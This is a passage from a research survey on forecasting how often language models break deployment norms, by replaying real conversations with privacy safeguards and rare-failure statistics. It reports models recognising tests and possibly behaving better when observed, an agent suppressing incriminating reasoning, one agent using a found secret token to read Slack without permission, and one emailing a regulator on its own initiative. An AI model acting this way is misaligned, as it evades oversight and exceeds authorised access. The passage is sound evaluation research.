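A developer could instead have a language model invent the conversations. This works well for the diet norm, because the developer can generate 300 prefixes that clearly state an age and see how the candidate responds. But invented conversations, like hand-written tests, can't show how often the failures occur in real use.

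In Wen and Li's experiment, people tried to tell 50 of the synthetic interviews from 50 real ones, and only 49.3% of their judgments were correct, about what guessing would give. But even if each synthetic conversation passes this test, the set can still contain too few angry users, long conversations or strange requests.

Synthetic text can also expose real people. Wen and Li's interviews were fictional but contained true facts about real people, and models identified almost half of those people. The researchers decided not to release the interviews. If a developer asks a model to write "a conversation like this one" from a real log, the result may also contain true facts that could identify someone.

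The most useful way to combine real and synthetic conversations is probably the reweighting described earlier. The developer counts the share of each kind of conversation in the real logs and measures the candidate's failure rate for each kind on synthetic examples. The real text then never has to leave the system that does the counting. The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the synthetic examples resemble real conversations, however, so the developer should check the failure rates for a few kinds by replaying real conversations.

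### Replay inside a secure environment

Another option is to keep more of the details and restrict who can see them. The candidate and the grader run on a closed system that holds the conversations, and only the counts leave it. The candidate receives the user's real age and country, so the replay keeps the facts the norm depends on.

The system must block more than downloads, because a candidate with live web search could send part of a conversation to a search engine, and a grader that explains its labels could repeat a name. Since models can recognise some people without searching, the developer should let only labels and totals leave the system, not free text. The developer also needs a few authorised people to check the labels inside the system.

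This arrangement could help outside evaluators, who could send their grader to the data instead of asking for a copy. Wen and Li are designing a hosted service with controlled access for their synthetic interviews. But the conversations in such a system are still personal data under the GDPR, so using them still requires consent or another lawful ground. The system also protects users only as long as it stays secure.

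### Differential privacy for published counts

Even a total can reveal something about one person. If a developer reports one unsafe reply about self-harm in a small country and a reader knows who had that conversation, the reader learns how the model answered. Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding random noise before publication. Let D be the data with one person's conversations and D′ the data without them. A method satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every possible set of published results and for both orders of D and D′,

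P(results from D) ≤ e^ε × P(results from D′).

With ε = 1, including or excluding one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of about 2.7. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

The standard method for counts draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero. If one person can change the count by at most m, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × m/ε. With N conversations and one graded reply from each, the standard deviation per 100,000 replies is

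100,000 × √2 × m / (N × ε).

For 200,000 conversations and ε = 1, the noise is about 0.7 if each person contributes one conversation and about 7 if each may contribute up to ten. GPT-5.4's real rates of 3.7 for self-harm and 5.2 for reinforcing delusions would still be readable with noise of 0.7. With noise of 7, a true rate of 5 could easily appear as 12 or as less than zero.

With one conversation per person, the privacy noise adds little to the uncertainty already in the sample. At a rate of 5.2 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 would contain about ten failures, and chance alone would give the measured rate a standard deviation of about 1.6 per 100,000. The privacy noise raises this to about 1.8. The noise also shrinks quickly as the sample grows. With 700,000 conversations, it falls to about 0.2 for one conversation per person and 2 for ten.

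Limiting each person to one conversation would seriously distort a sample from a small service whose heavy users supply much of the traffic. The limit would remove almost nothing from a random sample of 200,000 ChatGPT conversations, because ChatGPT receives billions of messages a day and the sample would rarely include the same person twice.

Publishing many counts requires more noise. If one reply could count as a failure in all 20 of OpenAI's categories, m would be 20 and the noise in each rate would have a standard deviation of about 14 per 100,000. If the developer counts each reply in at most two categories, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues published their real rates as raw frequencies, without added noise. The risk to any one user is small for worldwide totals from hundreds of thousands of conversations, but it would grow if OpenAI broke the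 rates down by country, age or week.

Adding noise to the published counts does not protect the stored conversations. A developer can add noise to the text itself, for instance by replacing words at random according to a formal rule. Li and colleagues included a method of this kind in their work on AURA, with ε between 10 and 140 for each token. Even at 10, changing one token can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. They warn that strong noise often damages the coherence of long texts. Replaying such text would mostly measure how the candidate responds to garbled messages.

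## Does a replay look and work like real use to the model?

A replayed chat looks much like real use to a model, because a real user wrote the messages. Agent work, in which the model runs commands and edits files, is harder to replay convincingly because the replay needs stand-ins for the original files and services. If the candidate recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave better than it would with users. The candidate may also fail in ways that would never occur in the product if the stand-ins return nonsense. Either problem would make the forecast less accurate.

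### What gives a test away

Many tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had a model sort conversations into tests and real traffic, its reasoning relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes a spreadsheet task that includes the line "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 treated the line as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 disregarded it and considered the structure of the task.

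Removing such cues may not be enough. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* that smaller models relied on a prompt's format to detect a test, while larger ones often inferred from the context that they were being tested. Even the larger models in the study were small by current standards.

A replayed chat avoids most of these cues, since the woman with the printer pages wasn't writing a test. But replaying it can add others. The de-identification software may leave "[LOCATION]" where she named her town, the system prompt may give a date in June when she mentions Christmas, and the earlier replies may not sound like the candidate's. A developer could check whether de-identification adds cues by having a model look for signs of a test in the same prefixes before and after cleaning.

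### Three measures on GPT-5.2

Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations with replays of GPT-5.2 on its own prefixes and with a collection of traditional tests. The tests included coding and mathematics problems as well as scenarios designed to provoke scheming or reward hacking. The researchers used three measures:

- Detection: a separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the whole conversation and labels it as real traffic or a test.
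- Spoken awareness: a monitor checks whether the model's chain of thought states that it is in a test of its alignment.
- Metagaming: another monitor looks for reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or monitor the model.

| Measure | Real traffic | Replays | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5.4% | within 2.6x of real traffic | 98.9% to 100% |
| Spoken awareness | 0.018% | within 2.6x of real traffic | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
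| Metagaming | 0.12% | within 2.6x of real traffic | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The detector's mistakes on real traffic mostly involved people informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments. A perfect replay would include these people too, so it should also score about 5%, not zero.

Metagaming is broader than awareness of a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives an example from a version of o3 that was still in training. Told not to use code for its calculations, the model reasoned that anyone inspecting the conversation would see the code, and decided to obey. Human reviewers also confirmed metagaming in samples of real traffic, in about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of internal Codex conversations. An accurate replay should reproduce this reasoning at the same rate as real use.

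The GPT-5.2 comparison makes the replay look better than it would in a forecast, partly because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a forecast, the candidate continues another model's conversations. The GPT-5.4 study partly fills this gap with a count of replies whose reasoning mentioned being in a test. GPT-5.2's real rate was 10.3 per 100,000. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast 2.7 and the real rate was 2.2, so the forecast was close even though GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies.

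The choice of traditional tests also favours the replays. OpenAI acknowledged in its June announcement that many of its traditional tests draw on production traffic and don't have this problem. One of them, Challenging Prompts, wasn't part of the comparison. The large gap between the replays and the tests that were compared therefore shows an advantage over artificial tests, but not over every alternative.

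Another developer has adopted a similar check. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model's spoken awareness in safety tests and in deployment traffic and finds the two consistent, except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. In those tests, Beam sometimes said that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which its developers think may help it resist. A developer that counted every such remark as a flaw in the test could penalise good behaviour.

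### Do similar rates mean similar behaviour?

Similar rates make it less likely that awareness of a test has distorted the forecast, but they can't rule it out, because the failures that matter are too rare to change the overall rate much. Suppose a candidate would give unsafe replies about self-harm in 10 of every 100,000 conversations in real use. If something in the replay reveals the test in five of those 10 and the candidate answers safely, the measured rate is half the real one. Even if the detector flags all five, the share of conversations it flags rises only from 5.400% to 5.405%. A developer testing a norm on self-harm should therefore measure awareness separately in conversations about self-harm.

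A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In all six models studied, a probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't show that the models used the distinction when replying. The probes may also have picked up differences in topic or format that have little to do with awareness.

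*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a function expects, to Python code in tests but not in deployment. If the hints appear but the model's reasoning never mentions a test, the model has probably recognised the test without saying so. This is useful for studying the problem, but a developer can't train such a marker into a release candidate without changing the model it wants to test.

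Training can also make awareness harder to see. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a model has recorded values above a required limit and is under pressure to falsify the log. Between a late stage of o3's training and its release, metagaming in this scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing the reasoning down.

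The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being in a test could reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which stated awareness had only a limited effect. It also cites a study that compared models' compliance with requests when they believed their replies were observed and when they did not, in which only five of 25 models showed a gap above 1%.

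Believing that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra before release, refers in the same card to past security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before acting outside their authorised scope. A replay that never led a model to make this mistake would miss a danger that exists in real use.

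A developer could measure the effect of test cues by adding an obvious one, such as a statement that someone will grade the reply, to a randomly chosen half of the replays and comparing the failure rates. If the obvious cue barely changes how often the candidate breaks the norm, the fainter cues in an ordinary replay probably matter little. The experiment works even if the model never mentions the cue, but the failure must be common enough for the rates to be compared.

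### Simulating the tools

Suppose that last month an engineer asked a coding agent why an overnight backup had failed. The agent read some logs, queried a database, called a service that timed out once, and edited three files. To replay the last step, the developer needs a realistic result for every command the new model might issue. But the system has since overwritten the logs, colleagues have changed the code, and the service no longer times out. If the new model used the live systems, it would get the wrong results and could do damage, such as deleting the backups.

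Williams and colleagues use a tool simulator instead. The candidate issues a command, and another language model writes what the tool would have returned. Without further information, the simulator would have to invent the contents of files it had never seen, so the researchers give it four aids:

- The original session. If the candidate repeats one of the old model's commands, the simulator can return the recorded result. For a similar command, it can adapt that result. It can also reproduce errors such as the timeout, which is important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. This aid helps less if the candidate takes a very different path.
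- The code as it stood. The simulator has an isolated copy of the code from the time of the session, including files that the engineer hadn't yet put under version control. If a command doesn't need the network or other outside systems, the simulator can run it on this copy and return the real output.
- A database of past tool results. Calls and responses from other sessions show what a particular tool's output usually looks like.
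- Read-only access to network services. The simulator can look up what a service would probably have returned, without changing anything.

Read-only access still shows the service as it is today, and a lookup can reveal confidential information to whoever runs the service. Old workspaces are also hard to rebuild. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which recovers them from real coding sessions, reports that some recovered workspaces still lacked core files after people had checked them for problems. If the test file is missing and the candidate claims that all tests passed, the developer can't tell whether the candidate would have lied in the real workspace.

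### Can a judge pick out the real session?

Williams and colleagues measured realism by showing a judge, based on GPT-5.4, two versions of a session's final turn and asking it to choose the real one. GPT-5.4 had written the real version during actual work, and GPT-5.5 had written the other in a replay with simulated tools. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the replay about half the time.

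It wrongly chose the replay 11.6% of the time with none of the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Each aid the researchers tested seemed to help on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up. The test drew on about 120,000 sessions run by OpenAI employees, all with the full state of the code available. Sessions that depended on something OpenAI couldn't recover might be harder to simulate.

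The 49.5% average doesn't show that every replay was realistic. It would be the same if the judge chose the replay in 70% of short sessions and 29% of long ones, with equal numbers of each. The researchers improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, which made the judge harder to fool but may also have fitted the simulator to that judge's weaknesses.

A more direct check compares how often the model misbehaves in replay and in real use. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates in each category were similar to those in real internal use. They also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but not the rates from its real coding work, so this study doesn't show how accurate agent forecasts are. Accurate chat forecasts don't guarantee accurate agent forecasts, because the largest chat errors came mostly from the replay setting.

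### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the same approach to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI also tested how realistic these replays were. When a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real session, it picked correctly 57.4% of the time and chose Astra's replay the other 42.6%.

This is further from 50% than the earlier result, but both the judge and the candidate were different, so the simulator hasn't necessarily become worse. The judge may also have noticed differences in how the models work, since other models produced the original sessions. Replaying a model on its own sessions would remove this difference.

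Astra's rate of spoken awareness is more worrying, at 9.6% in the replays compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative because the original sessions came from a mix of models, and Astra may simply mention tests more often. That is a fair caution about the 0.76%, but the judge's choices can't show what Astra noticed, because the judge compared two versions side by side while Astra was working within only one. A better comparison would be with Astra's rate of spoken awareness in its own internal work.

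OpenAI also reports that metagaming was almost equally common in production and in the replays, and says this adds to its confidence in the method. That similarity is hard to reconcile with a roughly thirteenfold gap in spoken awareness. The monitors may count different things, or the production figures may come from different models.

Astra's awareness of being tested could have suppressed roughly seven serious flags. Its reasoning showed awareness in about 5,200 of the 54,218 tasks, and Sol's overall rate of 0.135% would produce about seven flags in that many tasks. Adding them would raise Astra's total to about 41, still well below Sol's 73. This estimate assumes that the tasks in which Astra mentioned a test weren't unusually risky, and that it mentioned every test it recognised.

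The second assumption is doubtful. According to the card, Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The monitor in the replay judged misalignment from this reasoning, so Astra could have received fewer flags without behaving better. The risk is probably greatest for subtle faults such as hiding uncertainty. OpenAI's tests indicate that for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, highly destructive actions are incriminating enough without the reasoning.

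Milder flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra. But flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, became more frequent. In one serious case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages as that service, although nothing in the conversation gave it permission. A developer revising a norm on authorised access would need to count such cases separately, because the overall total would hide the increase.

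OpenAI revised the card several times in September 2026, but the change log lists no correction to the replay's counts. On September 9, OpenAI added that observing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in every setting. It also stressed that it measures only metagaming visible in the chain of thought, and removed a plot that compared metrics. On September 22, it corrected Astra's scores on a health test and noted updates to some of its other alignment tests. OpenAI presents the replay mainly as evidence about risks inside the company, because outside customers use Codex differently.

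Astra showed spoken awareness far more often in artificial scenarios. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found it in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because of these awareness rates and the short testing period. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions a similar case, in which a third-party evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because spoken awareness was too common. The rate in OpenAI's replay was lower than in Apollo's scenarios, but still far from the rate in the original sessions.

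### Re-creating real Claude Code sessions

A developer without a full record of a session could keep only the user's request and have a language model invent the rest. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic this is using Anthropic's Petri, in which an auditor model plays the user and makes up the tool results.

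In one experiment, the auditor received the first user message from each of 50 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Everything after that message was new, so these were re-creations rather than replays from a prefix. A copy of the tested model then compared each re-creation with the original session and chose the one that looked more like real use.

The researchers tried two ways of making the re-creations more convincing. DISH runs the tested model inside the real coding software. Critique refinement has a copy of the tested model criticise each of the auditor's planned actions, which the auditor then revises. Critique refinement helped with all four tested models and DISH helped with three, but combining them didn't help further. With the better of the two methods, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still chose the re-creation less than 20% of the time. Since the task was the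 same in both versions, the gap must come largely from what the auditor invented.

OpenAI's 42.6% and 49.5% suggest that keeping the real session up to the final turn helps. However, the two teams used different models, judges and tasks, and OpenAI's judge compared only one new turn, while the Claude models compared whole sessions. The more turns a model invents, the more chances it has to make an obvious mistake. If each turn independently had a 15% chance of containing one, about 80% of ten-turn sessions would contain at least one. A developer that extends a replay over many turns would face the same problem.

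More realistic tests can also reveal different failures. On a broader set of 149 invented scenarios, critique refinement raised the share of audits that looked more real than a genuine conversation from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Measured misbehaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6 but fell for GPT-5.5. The original scenarios often showed GPT-5.5 documented wrongdoing and gave it nobody to report it to, and it took drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. The more realistic versions rarely created that situation. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse blatantly harmful requests but more often went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work.

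An unrealistic test can therefore make one model look worse than it is and another look better. However, critique refinement led the auditor to stray further from the intended scenario, especially with GPT-5.5. The gains in realism remained when the researchers looked only at audits that kept to the scenario. The realism scores come from language models, and nobody checked them against human judgments.

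Research fellows donated some of the study's Claude Code transcripts for internal use only, so the team left them out of its published data. Outsiders can rerun the audits, but without those transcripts they can't repeat every comparison with real sessions.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also describe LURE, a method that replays the messages and tool results from a real agent session and adds an invented test request at the end. A developer could use it to test a norm that rarely applies, such as one on what an agent should do when it comes across a colleague's medical records. The test would show how the candidate behaves in that situation, but not how often the situation arises, because no user sent the request.

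## How rare a failure can a replay detect?

Even a perfectly realistic replay can't reveal a failure that never comes up in the sample. With 200,000 conversations, about as many as OpenAI took from each release before GPT-5.4, a developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs in 1.5 of every 100,000 replies. Showing that a revised norm has halved the rate of such a failure takes about 16 times as many conversations for each version. Newer statistical methods can reach rarer failures, but they depend on assumptions that are hard to check for those failures.

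### When no failure appears

If a candidate fails in a share p of its replies, the chance that N independent replies are all free of the failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 per 100,000. After 1 million, it could be 3 per million, which would mean up to 3,000 bad replies a day for a service that sends a billion. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic in reverse for their WildChat replays. They calculate that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

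The rule assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/N.

OpenAI's June announcement uses the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would have slightly less than a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would take 30 million. OpenAI also says that, in its experiments, it doesn't expect replay to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000. It doesn't explain this figure, which matches the size of its smaller samples. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. If one case does appear, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000. A sample of this size therefore has a fair chance of including a failure at roughly the stated limit, but the failure would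 have to be much more common for the replay to measure its rate.

### OpenAI's test for new kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues predicted that any new kind of misalignment would occur in fewer than about 2.9 per 100,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations. They then audited about 700,000 conversations and found none. By the rule of three, finding none in a sample of that size would give an upper bound of 0.43 per 100,000. Their threshold is almost seven times higher because they didn't assume the audit would detect a problem that appeared only once, and because they allowed for several unknown kinds of misbehaviour at once.

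The researchers assumed that the audit would find any new kind of behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs ten times on average will appear fewer than ten times in almost half of all samples, so the true rate has to be higher before the developer can be confident of seeing ten cases. To limit the risk of missing one unknown kind to 5%, the expected number of cases has to be about 15.7, or 2.2 per 100,000.

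With up to ten unknown kinds, there are ten chances to miss one. The researchers divided the 5% risk equally, so that each kind had at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Even if these chances simply add up, the total is no more than 5%. A behaviour with 20 expected cases meets this condition, since it appears fewer than ten times in about 0.5% of samples, and

20 / 700,000 ≈ 2.9 per 100,000.

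The limit of ten kinds is a guess, but raising it to 100 would increase the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000.

The assumption about the audit matters much more, and there is little evidence for it. The only behaviour the audit is known to have caught is calculator hacking, which was more common in GPT-5.1 than fabricated facts were in GPT-5.4 (322 per 100,000). At that rate, 200,000 replies would contain more than 600 cases. An audit that can find a behaviour with 600 examples might easily miss one with ten.

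Having ten cases of a failure to find also helps less than it seems to, because the audit can miss them all for the same reason. An auditing model that doesn't classify a certain kind of flattery as misaligned will miss it all ten times. If the audit instead had an independent 30% chance of flagging each case, it would flag at least one of the ten 97% of the time.

A developer could test the assumption by inventing new kinds of misbehaviour, planting ten examples of each in the sample, and checking which kinds the audit reports. If the audit found all of 20 planted kinds, the true share of kinds it misses could still be as high as 14%. To bring that bound below 5%, it would have to find all of 59 planted kinds. The invented kinds would also have to be as subtle as the real ones, which nobody can guarantee.

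The figure of 2.9 per 100,000 comes from the check after release, when OpenAI had 700,000 real conversations. The same standard applied to a replay of 200,000 conversations before release would rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur at rates above 10 per 100,000.

### Has the new norm halved the failure?

Comparing two rates takes far more conversations than seeing one case. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, with independent samples and a perfect grader, each version needs about

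n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

replies, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. If a revised norm should cut a failure from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000, n is about 940,000. The old version would then fail about 47 times and the new one 23 or 24 times. This is twice the 470,000 needed to detect a doubling from 5 to 10, because the absolute change is only half as large.

For any halving, the formula simplifies to about 47/p₁:

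| Old failure rate | Replies for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Replies per version to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per 100,000 | 6,000 | 94,000 |
| 5 per 100,000 | 60,000 | 940,000 |
| 0.5 per 100,000 | 600,000 | 9.4 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 470 million |

With 200,000 replies from each version, a developer could reliably detect a halving of the failure rate only if the old version failed at least 24 times per 100,000 replies. In GPT-5.2's real use, failures were that common in only three of the 11 disallowed-content categories: sexual content, harassment and help with violent crime. The Mental Health category, which covers replies that reinforce delusions, had a rate of 3.5 per 100,000, so detecting a halving there would take about 1.3 million replies per version.

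Giving both versions the same prefixes can reduce the number needed. In the best case, the new version fails only on prefixes where the old one also failed, and about 310,000 prefixes are enough to detect a fall from 5 to 2.5.

### Rare conversations and rare replies

A failure rate of one in a million could arise because one conversation in a million provokes the failure every time, or because every conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of provoking it. Most real failures probably lie between the two. A developer can look for rare replies by having the candidate answer the same prefix many times, but has to find the rare conversations themselves.

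Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing one reply per prompt can miss many failures. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available, safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

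Some models' rankings also changed with repeated attempts. Single answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were both harmful 1.6% of the time, but after 10,000 attempts Qwen had answered only 64% of the requests harmfully. The requests were openly harmful, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations.

### Oversampling risky conversations

A developer can look for rare failures by replaying more conversations of the kinds likely to go wrong, then giving each one less weight. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of their method. The weight is that kind's share of real traffic divided by its share of the sample, the same principle used to reweight for a changed mix of users.

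In an invented example, a classifier that takes little compute flags 1% of conversations as possibly involving delusions. The candidate's overall failure rate is 5 per 100,000, and 90% of the failures occur in flagged conversations. A developer who can generate 200,000 replies generates 50,000 for flagged conversations and 150,000 for the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% |
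| Share of sample | 25% | 75% |
| Weight per reply | 0.04 | 1.32 |
| Expected failures in the sample | 225 | 0.8 |

The weighted total is 225 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 1.32, or about 10 failures in 200,000, which gives the correct rate of 5 per 100,000. The standard error falls from 1.6 per 100,000 with a uniform sample to about 0.65. A uniform sample would need about 1.2 million replies to be as precise.

This gain depends on the classifier flagging the right conversations. It might flag users who claim to be prophets but miss the woman with the printer pages, who sounds like she has an office problem. The estimate would still be right on average, because the sample also includes unflagged conversations with a known probability. But each failure among them counts 33 times as much as a flagged one, so a few such failures could make the estimate vary widely from one sample to the next. A developer who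 dropped the unflagged group to save money would miss these failures entirely.

Oversampling also needs a strong signal to help much. Worsening sentiment, which Sheahan used to search past logs at OpenAI, only doubles the chance of a violation. If 10% of conversations showed it, even the best possible oversampling would reduce the number of replies needed by less than 2%.

OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively; 2026) is a method for finding better signals. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and a logistic classifier is a simple formula that turns that list into a probability. OpenAI describes LASER as combining these classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluation. The word "recursively" suggests a loop in which a reasoning model labels some conversations, and the classifier learns from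 those labels and selects more conversations for the reasoning model to label.

A loop like this makes it affordable to search millions of conversations, because the expensive model reads only a small fraction of them. But it tends to select conversations that resemble the failures it has already found, so it can miss failures that look different. To estimate a failure rate from the results, the developer also has to know how likely each conversation was to enter the sample. Without those probabilities, the developer has only a collection of hard cases, much like Challenging Prompts.

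### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records by studying how the largest floods are distributed. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic apply the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each prompt in a test set, they estimate the probability that the model shows a certain behaviour. They then fit a curve to the highest of these probabilities and extend it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

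In a simplified, invented example, a developer tests 1,000 prompts. One in 10 has a failure probability above 1 in a million, one in 100 above 1 in 100,000, and one in 1,000 above 1 in 10,000. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will have a failure probability above 1 in 1,000, even though none of the tested prompts did.

Jones and colleagues report that they could forecast how often prompts would exceed a risk threshold that no test prompt had crossed. The forecasts depended heavily on the shape of the curve they fitted. A log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data, moderately underestimated how risky the worst prompts were but vastly underestimated how often they would occur. A developer looking only at ordinary prompts might not notice that such a curve fits badly for the worst ones.

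The forecast also requires a probability for each prompt, and measuring these by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues instead used the probability that the model would produce a particular text chosen in advance, or certain telltale keywords. This works for a specific dangerous instruction but is harder to apply to a norm about delusions, because a model can agree with a delusion in many different ways.

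Angell and colleagues replaced this stand-in with estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They had a language model reword 309 requests 25 times each, then used 30% of the resulting 7,725 prompts to predict the risk of the worst prompts in the other 70%. The predictions were good, but they divided the prompts at random, so nearly every request in the larger group also had rewordings in the smaller one. A developer's future users, by contrast, will also raise subjects that nobody tested.

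A failure rate estimated from a single phrasing of a question can mislead. Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated 0.02% chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 45% chance of answering one harmless-looking rewording of it.

### Learning from a less safe version of the model

Developers can often make a version of their model that fails much more frequently, for instance by undoing part of its safety training. They can then study the failure in that version, where it is common, and calculate how rare it is in the candidate model.

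Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling, the weighting method that fails when a developer applies it to whole logged replies. They create the unsafe version by activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes. They have the unsafe version answer the prompt, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

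Suppose that 200 of 500 answers are harmful and each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0005. The estimated failure rate is 200 × 0.0005 / 500, or 2 in 10,000. If the developer had sampled the candidate directly 500 times, it would have seen no failures about 90% of the time.

The unsafe version can write only the opening of the answer and let the candidate write the rest, which keeps the weights from becoming uselessly large or small. The candidate's words contribute equally to both probabilities, so they cancel. The researchers also mix the two models' probabilities and search for the settings that give the steadiest estimates. The method matched direct sampling's results with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

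The researchers checked these estimates against 10,000 direct samples per prompt, which can't confirm anything much rarer than 1 in 10,000. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to verify by sampling. By the rule of three, 10,000 answers without a failure would establish only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. The experiments didn't include reasoning models or multi-turn conversations. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so most outside evaluators couldn't use it on a commercial model.

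Pernice and Aranguri use a different calculation in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They took Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy with its tendency to refuse removed. They then blended the scores that the two models give to each possible next word, which produced a series of models between the two. The logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the original. For example, if the rate is 10% at a 60% share of the original model, 1% at 70% and 0.1% at 80%, extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the original.

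For their main result, they selected prompts on which the model never complied in 100 attempts and tried to predict which would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000. Their method separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer attempts. This shows that the method ranks prompts by risk efficiently, but the ranking could be right even if the estimated rates were wrong by a factor of ten. They tested only one pair of models, and they acknowledge that the straight line they observed may not hold elsewhere.

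Both methods can fail if the unsafe version misbehaves differently from the candidate. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives the example of a model whose rare insult is "buffoon", while its unsafe version says "numbskull". Blending in the unsafe version makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so the line gives a rate that is far too low. In importance sampling, an unsafe version that almost never says "buffoon" will rarely produce the answers that should count most.

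This objection is serious for a norm about delusions. An unsafe version might tell the woman that her colleagues are plotting against her, while the candidate's real failure might be half a sentence conceding that the printer pages do look deliberate. A developer could compare the unsafe version's failures with the few real ones from production traffic, and distrust the estimate if they look different.

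### Estimates without access to the model's weights

Research on these estimators began with much simpler problems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, introduces *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. The 2024 paper compared methods for estimating how often a particular rare token would be a model's top choice for a single next token. By September 2026, researchers were estimating properties of whole replies from commercial models.

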